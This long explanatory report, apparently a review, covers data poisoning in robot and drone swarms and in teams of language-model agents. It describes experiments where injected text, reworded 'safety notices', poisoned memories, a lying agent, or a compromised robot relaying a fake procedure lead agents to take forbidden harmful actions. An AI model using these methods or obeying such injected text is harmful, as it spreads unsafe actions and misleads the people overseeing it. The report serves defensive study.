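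Pacheco and colleagues ran 200 trials with the real robots. In 160 of them, one to four attackers voted falsely, abstained, did both, or got in the other robots' way. The swarm never agreed on a false answer. One or two attackers delayed agreement by less than 50%, but three or four delayed it much more. Some attackers formed a wall in front of the red landmark. The ledger does not record who blocked whom, and in the longer simulations these attackers lost reputation more slowly than those that only voted falsely.

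Those simulations covered many successive decisions, always with four attackers among 12 robots. Honest voters gained tokens after each decision, so the attackers usually lost influence. The average time per decision fell from 6 minutes to 3.7 after about five agreements. In five of 400 trials, however, the attackers ended up with more than 60% of the tokens. The reputation system that normally weakens attackers can therefore entrench them if they win early. Pacheco and colleagues left these five trials out of their graphs because the system was operating beyond its intended limit, but an operator cannot know in advance that attackers will stay below a third.

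The limit applies to the whole swarm, which is an advantage over neighbourhood-based defences. Attackers who surround a victim gain no extra votes, although they can still delay its messages. A swarm of 48 can tolerate about 16 attackers wherever they are. However, holders of two thirds of the tokens have to take part in every decision, so decisions become slow if the robots are spread over a large area.

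### Letting newcomers in

All these swarms had a fixed list of members. Zakir and colleagues replaced it with the probation and expulsion votes described earlier, which they tested mostly in simulation. Letting a swarm grow can make its estimates more accurate. In a simulated arena about four times the usual size, 12 honest robots struggled to estimate the share of white tiles, but the error fell towards zero as more honest robots joined, up to a total of 30.

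The method works only while the swarm expels liars at least as fast as new ones arrive, and the tests made this difficult by adding new robots after every expulsion. If each expulsion brings *m* newcomers and a share *p* of them are liars, expelling one liar changes the number of liars by *pm* − 1 on average. In the hardest test, *m* was 2 and *p* was 1, so each successful expulsion left the swarm with one more liar, and the swarm recovered only once new liars stopped arriving. In another test, *m* was 3 and *p* was 0.5, so the number of liars still rose by an average of 0.5 per expelled liar, although the number of honest robots rose faster.

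Zakir and colleagues also tried the hardest test on physical robots, starting with eight honest ones in a one-square-metre arena. They made one run for each of the four combinations of crude or adaptive liars with a probation of one or ten valid reports. The numbers changed in much the same way as in matching simulations, but single runs cannot show how often the method fails. The task was also easier in one respect, because the researchers had a limited supply of robots and stopped adding newcomers once 24 were active, after which the swarm could only shrink.

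Newcomers to the open swarm could report and eventually vote, but only the founding robots could sign blocks. If lying robots gained the vote too early and expelled honest founders, the ledger could stall, which would prevent any further expulsions. An attacker can therefore stop the ledger without controlling it, by persuading the swarm to expel enough founders.

### Does a shared ledger bring back the centre?

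No single machine controls a swarm that maintains its own ledger, and if most of the robots are lost, any survivor still has a copy of the record. However, the ledger also provides much of what a central server would, because the robots all use the same list of reports, program and estimate instead of having to rely on information from their neighbours.

The statistical protection does not depend on the ledger. If a trusted computer had taken the median of the 24 reports, including the nine zeros, the result would have been halfway between the third- and fourth-lowest honest estimates, probably a little under 25%. The ledger lets the robots apply a similar filter without a trusted computer. Pacheco and colleagues accept that a blockchain is "not strictly necessary" for their method. The method needs some way to order reports, track tokens and make every robot run the same calculation, and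 a server could do all three.

A ledger can also coordinate robots' actions. In *Real-time Coordination of a Foraging Robot Swarm using Blockchain Smart Contracts*, Pacheco, Strobel and colleagues did this with a program on the ledger while the robots searched for resources, and called the program a "decentralized supervisor". The robots in the tile experiment instead moved by their own local rules and shared only the estimate. The foraging swarm still has decentralised hardware, but it fits the definition of a swarm less well because its joint behaviour no longer arises only from local interactions.

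The researchers who ran the 2023 experiment wrote on Robohub, a robotics website, that programs on a blockchain do not need a trusted third party to enforce them. This is a fair description of what happens after launch, as long as most of the robots that sign blocks are honest. But somebody has to write the rules and choose the first members before launch. Zakir and colleagues' robots could vote on which robots to expel, but not on the length of the probation or the number of votes required. The researchers suggest that human committees could set such rules, which would openly return some control to a central authority.

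The common record helps defenders by restoring the swarm-wide comparison that a robot with a few neighbours cannot make. But a false report that passes the filter enters the estimate that every robot uses, just as a false update that a server fails to reject reaches every member in the next round. The ledger also cannot check a reading against the world. Pacheco explains in *Swarm Oracle*, a doctoral thesis with the same main title as the paper, that a blockchain can handle only calculations that every participant can repeat exactly, which rules out noisy sensor readings.

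The shared program is a weakness because a mistake in it would affect every robot at once, however many copies of the ledger there were. Strobel and colleagues count the same property as an advantage, since an operator can change the behaviour of the whole swarm by changing one program instead of reprogramming each robot.

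## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

The robots in the tile experiments exchanged numbers, so a program could reject any report too far from the rest. That check can't be applied directly to the sentences that language-model agents exchange, because sentences have no median. Such an agent is a program that repeatedly sends a language model a text describing its task and situation, then acts on the reply, for example by sending a message to another agent or a command to a robot. Anyone who can insert false text into what the model receives may be able to change what the agent does.

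### How information becomes an instruction

Agents share text mainly by sending each other messages, passing on summaries of longer discussions, reading and writing a common memory (usually a searchable database), and retrieving documents that somebody else wrote. This text goes into the same input as the agent's instructions. The program may label the instructions "task" and the shared text "observations", but the labels don't guarantee that the model will treat the observations only as information.

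False text can change an agent's behaviour without containing a command. For example, a drone that reads "the northern strip is already searched" will skip the strip. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots run by foundation models, describes this as ordinary content acquiring physical authority. Stored memories can have a similar effect. According to *SMSR* (2026), which proposes a defence against memory poisoning, retrieved memories serve as examples that shape the agent's later behaviour.

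Models make some distinction between orders and observations, but it is easy to get around. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) told a simulated kitchen robot to break two objects. The robot ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. It attempted 50% of the breakages when they added a bare command to its task, and 20% when they put the same command among its observations. When they reworded the command as a safety notice, it attempted 60% with the notice in its task and 70% with the notice among its observations. Each figure comes from only five runs, but the rewording seems to have made the robot at least as likely to follow a command in its observations as one in its task.

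### Messages that pass and memories that stay

A malicious message becomes data poisoning when an agent stores it or a summary of it. Until then, it is only false data injection. Liu and colleagues note that a one-off message often loses its effect when it leaves the input, while an agent can retrieve a poisoned memory repeatedly and treat it as experience.

*SMSR* points out that nearly every interaction adds something to a language-model agent's memory, so an attacker can use the same route by which the agent learns. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), which presents a memory tool, lists three ways false entries can get into memory: a malicious agent writes them, an honest agent stores false outside data as trusted, or an agent behaves well for a long time before it starts to write them.

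Attackers can usually get poison into an agent's memory easily. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tested five memory systems, and four of them stored some form of the poison almost every time. The fifth, Mem0, did so in 61% of attempts, possibly because it uses a language model to extract facts and loses some of the other content. In all five systems, the attack succeeded more often in the task during which the poison arrived than in later ones. But a stored entry can affect many later tasks. If it had an independent 5% chance of spoiling each one, it would have a 92% chance of spoiling at least one of the next 50.

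### One false witness among five agents

*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue et al., 2026) studied what happens when one of five agents lies. The agents had separate memories, and no central agent planned and assigned the work. Each agent could read all the others' public statements, so the network was fully connected, unlike a true swarm, where agents interact only locally. All five agents in a run used the same model, either GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5.

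Each agent saw part of a story in which characters move an object around, and the group had to work out where it ended up. In one story, a turnip goes from a pantry to a box, then to a bottle and back to the pantry. Only Hannah and Lucas see the last move. In the dishonest version, Hannah claims that the turnip later went back to the bottle.

When all agents were honest, at least three of the four agents other than Hannah's counterpart agreed on the right place in 72.5% of 360 runs. With one liar, this fell to 14.2%. In about half of the failures, a majority chose the liar's location, and in the rest the agents did not agree. Grok-4.5 performed best when all agents were honest but worst when one lied.

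The lie is hard to refute because it doesn't contradict the honest witness. Lucas saw the turnip go to the pantry. Hannah agrees, but adds a later move that he may not have been there to see. Believing the most recent report is a sensible rule if witnesses are honest. This probably explains why inventing an extra move did more damage than passing off an old report as a new one. The test was also severe, because the liar was one of only two witnesses to the end of the story.

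About 85% of the final gap between the honest and dishonest runs appeared as soon as the agents read each other's first accounts, before any discussion. Three rounds of discussion then widened the gap, as honest groups became more accurate and deceived groups less so. Among the three agents that had not seen the last move, the share of statements endorsing the liar's location rose to 70.7%, while the share endorsing the honest witness's location fell to 25.4%.

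Yan and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.5 on 120 stories, removing the key witness before the discussion. When the witness left without giving an account, the other four agents found the truth in 93 runs. When it lied before leaving, they found the truth in only 37, because honest agents kept repeating the false claim. A group that expels a malicious member therefore also has to withdraw what that member told the others.

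Adding three observers with no evidence of their own reduced majorities for the false location by 90%, but it also reduced majorities for the true location. The observers made the group less certain without making it more accurate, which helps only if a wrong decision is worse than no decision.

### Links, orchestrators and the word "swarm"

Groups of language-model agents can make more errors when they have more communication links. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) started with fully connected groups and removed links at random until only a chain was left. The researchers made one agent give a wrong answer and counted how often this turned the group's final answer from right to wrong. This happened most often in the fully connected groups and up to 19% less often in the chain.

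Extra links helped in gossip learning, but Raynal and colleagues added them only between honest members, whereas removing links at random also removes links to the faulty agent. The way members combine data also matters, because averaging dilutes a false value, while a language-model agent can fully accept a false claim from a single persuasive sentence.

An orchestrator can make a group of agents more or less robust, depending partly on whether the attacker controls it. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) found that malicious agents were most effective in general planning roles, such as the planner or the "CEO". *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (2025) tested harmful requests, not false data, and found that a central orchestrator sometimes passed on harmful intent more efficiently than a decentralised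 group did. On one benchmark, the attack rate was 83.7% for the centralised system Magentic and 73% for the decentralised system Swarm. Other centralised systems had very different rates from Magentic, so whether a system was centralised was a poor predictor of its attack rate.

*TAMAS* (2025), another benchmark, explains that agents in the "Swarm" arrangement take turns, and the current agent chooses the next by handing over the task. The name is misleading because drones in a swarm all act at once on local information, so the "Swarm" results are weak evidence about them.

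### Robot teams that talk to each other

The InfectBot experiments, reported in *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), come closer to a swarm. They simulated robots that each had their own language-model agent and messaged each other without an orchestrator. The robots had to patrol a warehouse without leaving their zones, work in a hospital without filming private areas, or escort hazardous cargo. The attacker could communicate with only one robot. It first persuaded that robot to adopt a made-up coordination procedure and pass it on, then used the procedure to trigger forbidden actions.

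Of 832 unsafe events, the first robot directly triggered 320, and messages forwarded by other robots triggered 512 (61.5%). In 368 cases, the influence had travelled at least three hops. In the escort task with the model Kimi-K2, the attack compromised the whole team in an average of three rounds.

GPT-5.1 got a perfect security score when the researchers directly tested its resistance to unsafe requests from outsiders, but this resistance did not protect the team. In the warehouse, its score for spread between robots was 0.62 out of 1, not much below the 0.69 of the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo. A robot may refuse a stranger's request but accept the same request when it arrives as a routine message from a teammate. The spread scores probably overstate how far a single message would spread on its own, because the published attack procedure picks the next robot to target and retries those that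 have not yet complied.

The same group then compared peer-to-peer links with central planning in *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It simulated teams of three to nine robots using GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, in three arrangements:

- **Peer-to-peer:** the robots talk directly and have no planner.
- **Planner first:** a central planner proposes a plan, and the robots then work out the details by talking directly.
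- **Planner throughout:** the robots report only to the planner, which revises the plan and gives each robot its assignment.

Only the first arrangement is fully decentralised. It did worst, with an average unsafe-action score of 0.895, compared with about 0.61 for planner-first teams and 0.344 for planner-throughout teams. The score is roughly the share of possible violations that occurred, with extra weight for those that took more steps, so it can exceed 1.

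The peer-to-peer figure can't be fairly compared with the others, because the peer-to-peer teams did the three InfectBot tasks, while the teams in both planner arrangements did two different ones. In the first of those two tasks, six ground robots and three drones patrolled a warehouse. In the second, eight robots matched items to carriers after inspecting them. The table pools the published counts for the three models. An insider controlled one robot, while an outsider could only talk to one.

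| Task and attacker | Safety rules in the robots' instructions | Planner first, then peer messages | Planner throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, outsider | Yes | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Patrol, outsider | No | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Patrol, insider | Yes | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Patrol, insider | No | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Matching, outsider | Yes | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Matching, outsider | No | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Matching, insider | Yes | 0.43 | 0.27 |
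| Matching, insider | No | 0.70 | 0.38 |

Direct messages between robots did worse in seven of the eight rows. If a robot falsely tells a teammate that a zone is clear, the teammate can act on the claim at once. If the robots report only to a planner, the claim affects other robots only through the planner's assignments, and the planner can first compare it with other reports. With safety rules in place, an outsider's claim entered the team's coordination in 46% of planner-first cases and 30% of planner-throughout cases.

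Without safety rules, the planner's advantage was small against an insider in the patrol task and became a disadvantage against an outsider in the matching task. The attacker also could not compromise the planner, so the result resembles the comparison between gossip learning and an honest server. It would probably be very different if the attacker controlled the planner.

Huang and colleagues also tested a filter that checks each message for supporting evidence and attaches a warning if it finds none. The share of cases with a violation fell from 70.0% to 36.6%. In some settings, the robots repeated the false claim more often than before but acted on it less, which suggests that they passed on the warnings along with it. The test used one model and three runs per setting.

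The evidence is still limited. Of the 58 attack records Liu and colleagues collected up to August 2026, only four cover communication between robots or agents, and two of those are the studies by Huang's group. Only two cover memory and retrieved context. The robot experiments described here all took place in simulation, mostly with models well behind the best of late 2026.

### One shared memory or many separate ones

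When agents share a memory store, one poisoned entry can reach every agent that reads it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, cites evidence that poison spreads more readily through shared memories than through independent ones. It also describes "memory contagion", in which biased records affect later agents that use the same memory. In that work, no level of contamination was safe, even with an idealised process for consolidating the records.

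Nagaraja and colleagues tested what happens when robots share less information. In their system, central software called an orchestrator directs two or three simulated robots, normally by sending all their observations to the language model in one request. When the researchers put a false safety notice in the first robot's observations, the second robot carried out harmful actions in all five runs, but the first robot never did so when the notice was in the second robot's observations.

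They attribute this to the model choosing the first robot's action before it read the second's observations. That is doubtful, because a language model reads the whole request before it starts to answer. The model may instead have tended to give the extra job to robots later in the list, since the second robot also did most of the harm when both received the notice.

The researchers then gave each robot its own request containing only its own observations. In a new set of runs, the second robot misbehaved in three of five runs with a joint request and in none of five with separate requests. That difference alone could be luck, but adding the earlier joint-request runs makes it eight of ten against none of five, which is much harder to explain by chance.

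However, the robots still shared a memory, and a more carefully written warning reached the second robot through it. The warning presented the harmful act as a way to protect the objects that robot was handling. It entered the shared memory in all five runs and appeared in the second robot's stated reasoning in four, but led to a harmful action in only one, after the robot had finished its real task. Separate memories would have stopped the warning from spreading this way, but the researchers did not test them and expected them to make coordination worse.

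Agents that cannot share data can fail completely when their tasks depend on one another's results. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), four agents worked on tasks of this kind. As a group, they succeeded in 49 of 50 simulated worlds in one set of tests and 47 of 50 in another when they had a shared store, but never succeeded with private stores. The tasks made failure with private stores almost certain, because no agent could succeed without a value that another had found. A drone that can search its own strip without help would lose much less from not sharing data.

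Separate memories also make false entries harder to remove. If ten drones share a store and one entry wrongly marks a strip as searched, an operator can delete that entry once, and the store's log can show which drones read it. If each drone has its own memory and four have stored the claim, the operator has to find four entries, possibly in four different wordings, while the drones are in the air. Deleting a shared entry may still not remove the claim completely, because drones that read it may already have repeated it in messages or summaries. Someone must also have permission to delete entries, and an attacker who gained that permission could erase true ones.

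Giving agents separate memories may not isolate them. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and switched off their memory. Some of the agents still passed the goals on through shared files.

A compromise is to keep a common store but record where each entry came from and limit who can read it. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built such a service, MemClaw, and tested it in live use. Different customers' data stayed separate, but within one customer's group an agent could bypass its read limits by requesting an entry by its identifier. Until the developers fixed this fault during the study, the limits would not have stopped a poisoned entry from spreading beyond the agents allowed to read it.

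## What the record of deployed systems shows

There appears to be no confirmed public case of data poisoning harming a deployed decentralised swarm, or of false data injection spreading from drone to drone in the field. Such spread has occurred in simulations, where spoofing one drone made another crash. Attackers have jammed and spoofed thousands of real drones, and researchers have found a serious vulnerability in a public network of language-model agents, but none of these cases involved a poisoned swarm. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that swarms are safe, because few true swarms are in service and a poisoning might never become publicly known.

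### Few true swarms in service

Much of what people call a drone swarm is one person directing many drones. In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Robert Tollast writes that developers have demonstrated swarms in live-fire trials, but nobody has used them "on any meaningful scale" on Ukraine's battlefields. He calls even Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian bombers, which used 117 partly autonomous drones, only "swarm-like".

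The main exception is software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. In a typical mission, according to The Decoder, a human marks the target area and authorises the attack. A reconnaissance drone maps a route, two armed drones follow, and the drones decide among themselves which one strikes and when. Analysts it cites regard this as the first consistent use of swarm technology in combat. This is compatible with Tollast's view, because frequent flights by teams of three do not amount to large-scale swarming.

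In *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026), Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, defines a swarm strictly, as a group in which every member knows everything about all the others and can decide without a leader. The company puts a swarm's maximum size at 690 drones, but as of May 2026 it was still working to bring groups of ten or more small attack drones into operational use. Kupriienko accepts that cooperative autonomy is not yet widespread.

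In a team of three drones, false data can't spread beyond the sender's immediate neighbours, so the multi-hop effects seen in simulations can't occur. The team is also too small to tolerate a drone that sends false data when messages are unsigned, since Lamport and colleagues proved that this takes at least four members.

### Jammed drone shows

The best-known mass failure of drones happened at a light show over Hong Kong's Victoria Harbour in October 2018, when 46 of 100 drones fell. McCarthy, Zheng and Tsang attribute the failure to GPS jamming in *HK$1 million in damage caused by GPS jamming*. The drones had a system for returning to their take-off point, but a tourism official said the interference was so strong that many dropped. An initial police investigation ruled out hacking, according to the South China Morning Post's *Drone display at Hong Kong Wine & Dine Festival cancelled*.

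Yao and colleagues cite the Hong Kong drone show as a real attack on satellite navigation, but those drones were jammed, whereas the paper simulated spoofing. Jamming drowns out the satellite signal and leaves a drone without a position, while spoofing gives it a false one.

They were probably not a swarm either. McCarthy and colleagues call the show choreographed, and Tollast notes that operators program drone light shows entirely in advance. The published accounts don't describe this show's control software, so the drones may have had some ability to avoid one another, but a fixed script is by far the most likely explanation. If so, no drone chose its path from its neighbours' reports, and a lost drone could not mislead the rest. The drones failed together because they all depended on the same signal. The show is therefore good evidence that large numbers alone don't protect drones, but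 it can't show whether decentralised decision-making helps an attacker.

A larger show by the Chinese company Ehang went wrong in a similar way when 496 of its 1,374 drones lost their positions. CGTN's *Why Ehang's record-breaking 1,374-drone show became a disaster?* quotes an apology in which the company blamed "targeted jamming" by unknown sources. Drone enthusiasts soon offered other theories.

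### Spoofed weapons and stray drones

The war in Ukraine has produced far more evidence of false data. Euronews (2024) reported in December that 45% of the drones in one Russian attack had gone missing because of Ukrainian interference. Ukraine's newer Lima system sends false satellite coordinates to incoming weapons, some of which calculated their position as Peru. Lima has jammed more than 20,500 Shahed attack drones in 18 months, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new air defense system convinces Russian missiles they are in Peru*.

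Most of the evidence comes from the people who build and operate Lima. The commander of its unit said Lima had suppressed 58 of 59 Kinzhal missiles, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem* (2026). The head of electronic warfare for Ukraine's land forces confirmed the figure, but he is also on the Ukrainian side. The air force's count showed a sharp fall in Kinzhal attacks, which supports the claim without proving it.

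The commander also described a signal that loads false satellite data into a weapon's receiver, where it remains long after the weapon leaves the area. This is the nearest thing to data poisoning in the military record, because the harm outlasts the attack. However, the false data stays in that one receiver, and other weapons don't learn from it or read it as shared memory.

Shaheds arrive in large groups and are often called swarms, but the reports describe each drone being misled by its own false coordinates, not by another drone's. The reports also describe interference over wide areas, whereas the attacks simulated by Yao and colleagues depend on spoofing one drone while its neighbours still receive true positions. The war shows that false coordinates can divert many weapons, but it does not show that anyone has carried out this more selective attack on a swarm in combat.

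It can be hard to tell even whether an attacker falsified data or only blocked it. In March 2026, Ukrainian drones crashed in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia, one of them into a power station chimney. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), from the Polish research centre OSW, gives Russian electronic warfare as the likely cause. On 7 May another drone struck an empty oil tank in Latvia, according to Meduza (2026), and on 19 May a NATO jet shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia.

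Ukraine's foreign ministry told Reuters that it had intelligence of Russia deliberately sending Ukrainian drones towards the Baltic states (*Analysis-Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank*, 2026). A jammed drone may drift anywhere, so steering one to a chosen country would probably require spoofing, which feeds it false positions. But a Ukrainian military source said that investigators were still trying to work out how Russia was doing it. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the drones were coordinating with one another.

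### An open database on a network of agents

Moltbook, a social network on which language-model agents post and chat, became popular in early 2026. The security company Wiz found that Moltbook's main database was open to anyone who knew where to look. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the fault gave full read and write access to the platform's data and exposed 1.5 million access tokens. Fortune (2026) reported that Wiz's researchers confirmed they could change live posts. An entry in the AI Incident Database notes that an outsider could therefore have altered the data that agents were reading.

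This would have been data poisoning through shared memory, on a far larger scale than in any experiment with language-model agents. Wiz reported the fault to the developer, who quickly fixed it. The attack was possible, but no account of anyone using the fault to mislead agents appears to have emerged. The summary in the OECD's *Moltbook AI Social Network Hit by Major Security Breach and Scams* (2026) concerns exposed keys, messages and user data.

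Some agents tried to manipulate others through ordinary posts. SecurityWeek reported that the security company Permiso had found agents instructed to insert commands into text that other agents would read. False identities would also have been easy to create. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune that he could register a million agents in minutes. It is unknown how many agents acted on the malicious posts.

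Moltbook is also a poor test of decentralisation. The agents had no common task, and about 17,000 people ran the 1.5 million agents, or about 88 each on average. The most serious weakness was the central database, which would have let one intruder change what every agent read. A network without a common store would not have had this weakness.

### Why a real case might stay hidden

Armed forces have reasons to keep quiet about poisoned drones. An attacker who announces a success gives the victim reason to retrain its models. Victims also have reason to stay silent, since disclosing an attack would show other enemies what works. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, discusses the possibility of the United States secretly poisoning an adversary's AI and warns that adversaries could do the same to American systems.

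The damage can also look like an ordinary fault. When organisers cancelled a Hong Kong drone show on the eve of China's National Day in 2024, they first described a technical problem and then blamed a solar storm for disrupting the positioning signal, the South China Morning Post reported. They had the drones and the records and faced no enemy, whereas investigators of a failed attack may have only wreckage in hostile territory. If the fault lay in a model's training data, inspecting even an intact drone would show only that it had followed its model correctly.

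When asked whether one drone's mistake could set off a chain of wrong decisions in a swarm, Kupriienko agreed that mistakes were possible. He said Swarmer tests its system so that engineers can trace every error to its cause and prevent it from recurring in battle. However, such tests could easily miss a backdoor.

These reasons make the absence of known cases hard to interpret. They do not show that secret cases exist, and the small number of true swarms would be enough to explain why none are known.

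### Where exposure is growing

Swarmer says that Ukrainian forces have flown more than 100,000 missions with its software since April 2024, up from the 70,000 that Defense One (2025) reported in September 2025. Both figures come from the company, and some of the missions may not have been swarm flights. In a letter to investors quoted by Aeronaut, Erik Prince, who backs the company, said that these missions enable "continuous refinement" of Swarmer's machine-learning models.

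This kind of learning makes data poisoning possible. If Russian forces arranged decoys that Swarmer's engineers later labelled as real targets, the next model could learn the mistake, and every drone that received the update would then have it. The company probably collects the records and trains the models itself, so the weakness would lie in a central process and would be much the same if the drones were remotely piloted instead of deciding for themselves.

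Scaleout, a Swedish company, and AI Verse, a French one, are combining federated learning with computer-generated images to train military vision models. According to Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* (2026), federated learning is appealing because combat footage is often too secret to move. But if the footage stays put, nobody at the centre can check it for false labels. An attacker could also poison the model before the drones recorded anything, by corrupting the supplier's image generator.

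Defence organisations operating in Ukraine use or are testing AI Verse's images, and Sweden's defence minister has presented Scaleout's platform as infrastructure for active defence programmes. The project closest to a learning swarm, FEDAIR, is still investigating how to use federated learning across networks of drones and sensors. *Synthetic and federated training* (Thomas, July 2026) described real-time battlefield learning for drones as "increasingly being considered". Such learning would leave less time to check new data before drones acted on it. None of these sources describes drones in service that train by gossip learning, the design in which most of the simulated backdoors spread.

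The British Army's *Strength in swarms* reports that British, American and Australian drone swarms exchanged information directly in a 2026 trial exercise. If such links enter service, one country's false readings could mislead another's drones, whose operators might know little about how the first country checks its data.

Shared software carries a related risk. *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) summarises a talk by the security researcher Nick Aleks on MAVLink, a message format used by many hobby and commercial drones and some military ones. Aleks proposed infecting one drone and using its trusted status to compromise other drones or the control station. Keeping a human in central control does not rule out this attack, because the control station is also a target.

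Purchase figures are a poor measure of exposure to data poisoning. The US military announced in November 2026 that it had delivered over 25,000 autonomous and counter-drone systems to its forces in and around the Middle East (Soldier Systems Daily, 2026), but the announcement does not establish that any of them act as a swarm. Plans to build swarms can also fail. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) describes a Russian group that used an AI coding tool to try to build a fully autonomous swarm of attack drones. The AI company Anthropic said it had disrupted the work.

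### Data corruption as strategy, and the official advice

Defence analysts increasingly treat data itself as a target. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) warn in *The Data Is the Target* that military reliance on AI analysis makes data corruption a possible strategy. They cite decision-support systems in the United States, Russia, China and Israel, including one that the US military has used for targeting in the Iran conflict. The Israeli research institute INSS (2026) calls data poisoning "a major strategic vulnerability" because people encounter its effects later without seeing the original manipulation. The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* adds that civilian and military systems share datasets, so poisoned data aimed at one can reach the other.

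These warnings mainly concern large systems that gather data for human commanders. They support the view that states have a motive to poison military data, but such a state might poison a central targeting system rather than a few drones that share their readings.

The most detailed official advice, *AI Data Security* (2025), is also written for centralised systems. The US National Security Agency wrote it with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It warns that public datasets can be cheap to poison, because many are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy expired ones and replace the images there. For one large image collection, enough control for an effective attack could cost as little as $60. A drone whose vision model learned from that collection could be poisoned before it joined a swarm. The agencies' advice to check each download against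 a digital fingerprint of the original applies fully to this case.

Other parts of the advice fit less well once members learn from one another in the field.

| Official advice | What it takes for granted | Difficulty in a learning swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect and sign a dataset before accepting it | Somebody can see the whole dataset | Each member sees only its own data and its neighbours' messages |
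| Remove statistical outliers before training | There is enough pooled data to know what is normal | Honest data from another place can look like an outlier |
| Stop training if the database fails its certificate check | One organisation controls the training run | Members train separately and may have no common way to stop |
| Require suppliers to certify their data and models | Each supplier is known and accountable | A neighbour's update may already mix data from many members |
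| Keep a signed record that nobody can secretly alter | Somebody maintains the record | Members can maintain it together, but this takes time and storage |

The agencies mention federated learning only as a way to protect privacy, and describe it as having a central aggregator. Their advice on data collected from the open web is more relevant to swarms, because nobody controls the web either. They suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites, much as robots compare reports from many neighbours. An attacker who controls enough sites or neighbours can defeat either check by faking the agreement.

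They also offer a rule for telling poisoning from data drift, the natural change in a system's inputs over time. Under this rule, abrupt changes are more likely to be attacks and slow ones drift. An operator using it would probably have mistaken the effect of the adaptive liars simulated by Zakir and colleagues for drift, because they shifted the swarm's estimate only gradually.

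## Why poisoning in a swarm is hard to detect

Even a fairly accurate detector can harm a swarm, because poisoned members are usually rare. Suppose 5 of 100 members are poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of poisoned members and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. On average, it flags 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 poisoned members and 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 honest ones. If the swarm excluded every flagged member, it would lose more honest members than poisoned ones on average, and there would still be a 41% chance that at least one poisoned member remained.

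The same detector's alarms are much more reliable when many members are poisoned. With 30 poisoned members, it would flag an average of 27 of them and only 3.5 honest ones. An operator who doesn't know how many members are poisoned therefore can't tell how far to trust an alarm.

A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. In that case, a swarm that excluded only members flagged by both checks would lose about 0.24 honest members on average and still catch about four poisoned ones. But a drone over unusual ground looks unusual every time, so repeated checks may keep flagging the same honest drone.

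The same arithmetic would apply to a central monitor, but in a swarm each member judges its own neighbours. If six neighbours independently judge an honest member, the chance that at least one flags it is 26%, so members may disagree about whom to trust.

### Obstacles that come from having no centre

No member of a swarm sees all the data. *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues, 2026) points out that a server can compare each update with everyone else's, while a gossip member receives only a small, changing sample. Outliers are hard to detect in small samples. Suppose a member holds the value 10 and its neighbours report 9, 10, 11 and 30. The mean is 14 and the standard deviation is about 8, so the 30 is only two standard deviations from the mean. A common rule flags values more than three standard deviations away, but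 among five values none can be more than two away, because an extreme value also increases the standard deviation. Among 100 values, the limit is almost ten.

*Beyond Passive Aggregation* avoids this problem by measuring how far a value is from the median in units of the typical distance from the median, which puts the 30 at 20 units away. But the median of five values fails once three are false, and an attacker can supply three false values out of five more easily than 51 out of 100.

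A Byzantine member can also send different values to different neighbours. It might report 9 to one and 12 to another, both of which look plausible. Signatures would expose the discrepancy, as they do with conflicting orders, but only if the two neighbours compared what they received. Comparing takes extra messages and may be impossible if the neighbours are out of each other's range. A central monitor receives one report from each member, so it doesn't need to compare copies.

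Many detectors need history that a swarm loses as its members and links change. In *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, a member that audits its neighbours gives each a trust score, starting at 0.5, and uses only models from those scoring above 0.4. If each new audit counted for 10% of the score, a neighbour that failed every audit completely would get two models accepted before its score fell below 0.4. In a moving swarm, it could then fly to a new neighbour and start again at 0.5. A central monitor could keep one record per drone wherever it flew, as long as attackers couldn't take new identities.

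Finally, a swarm has no single correct behaviour for a monitor to check against. In a centrally planned fleet, a monitor can compare each drone's position with the plan, although the plan itself may rest on poisoned data. A swarm can cover a field in many equally good ways, and two runs from the same start may differ because of wind or chance. A gap in the search may come from false data, an obstacle or chance.

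### Obstacles that a central monitor would share

Honest members' reports differ, and both neighbours and a central monitor can mistake the difference for poisoning. Zakir and colleagues' robots set their threshold for suspicion according to the spread of the estimates. This protects honest robots on patchy ground but lets liars deviate just as far without raising suspicion. In their simulations, voters expelled honest robots more often when liars stayed close to the shared estimate than when they always reported zero. A central monitor has the advantage that it can compare robots that visited the same place at different times.

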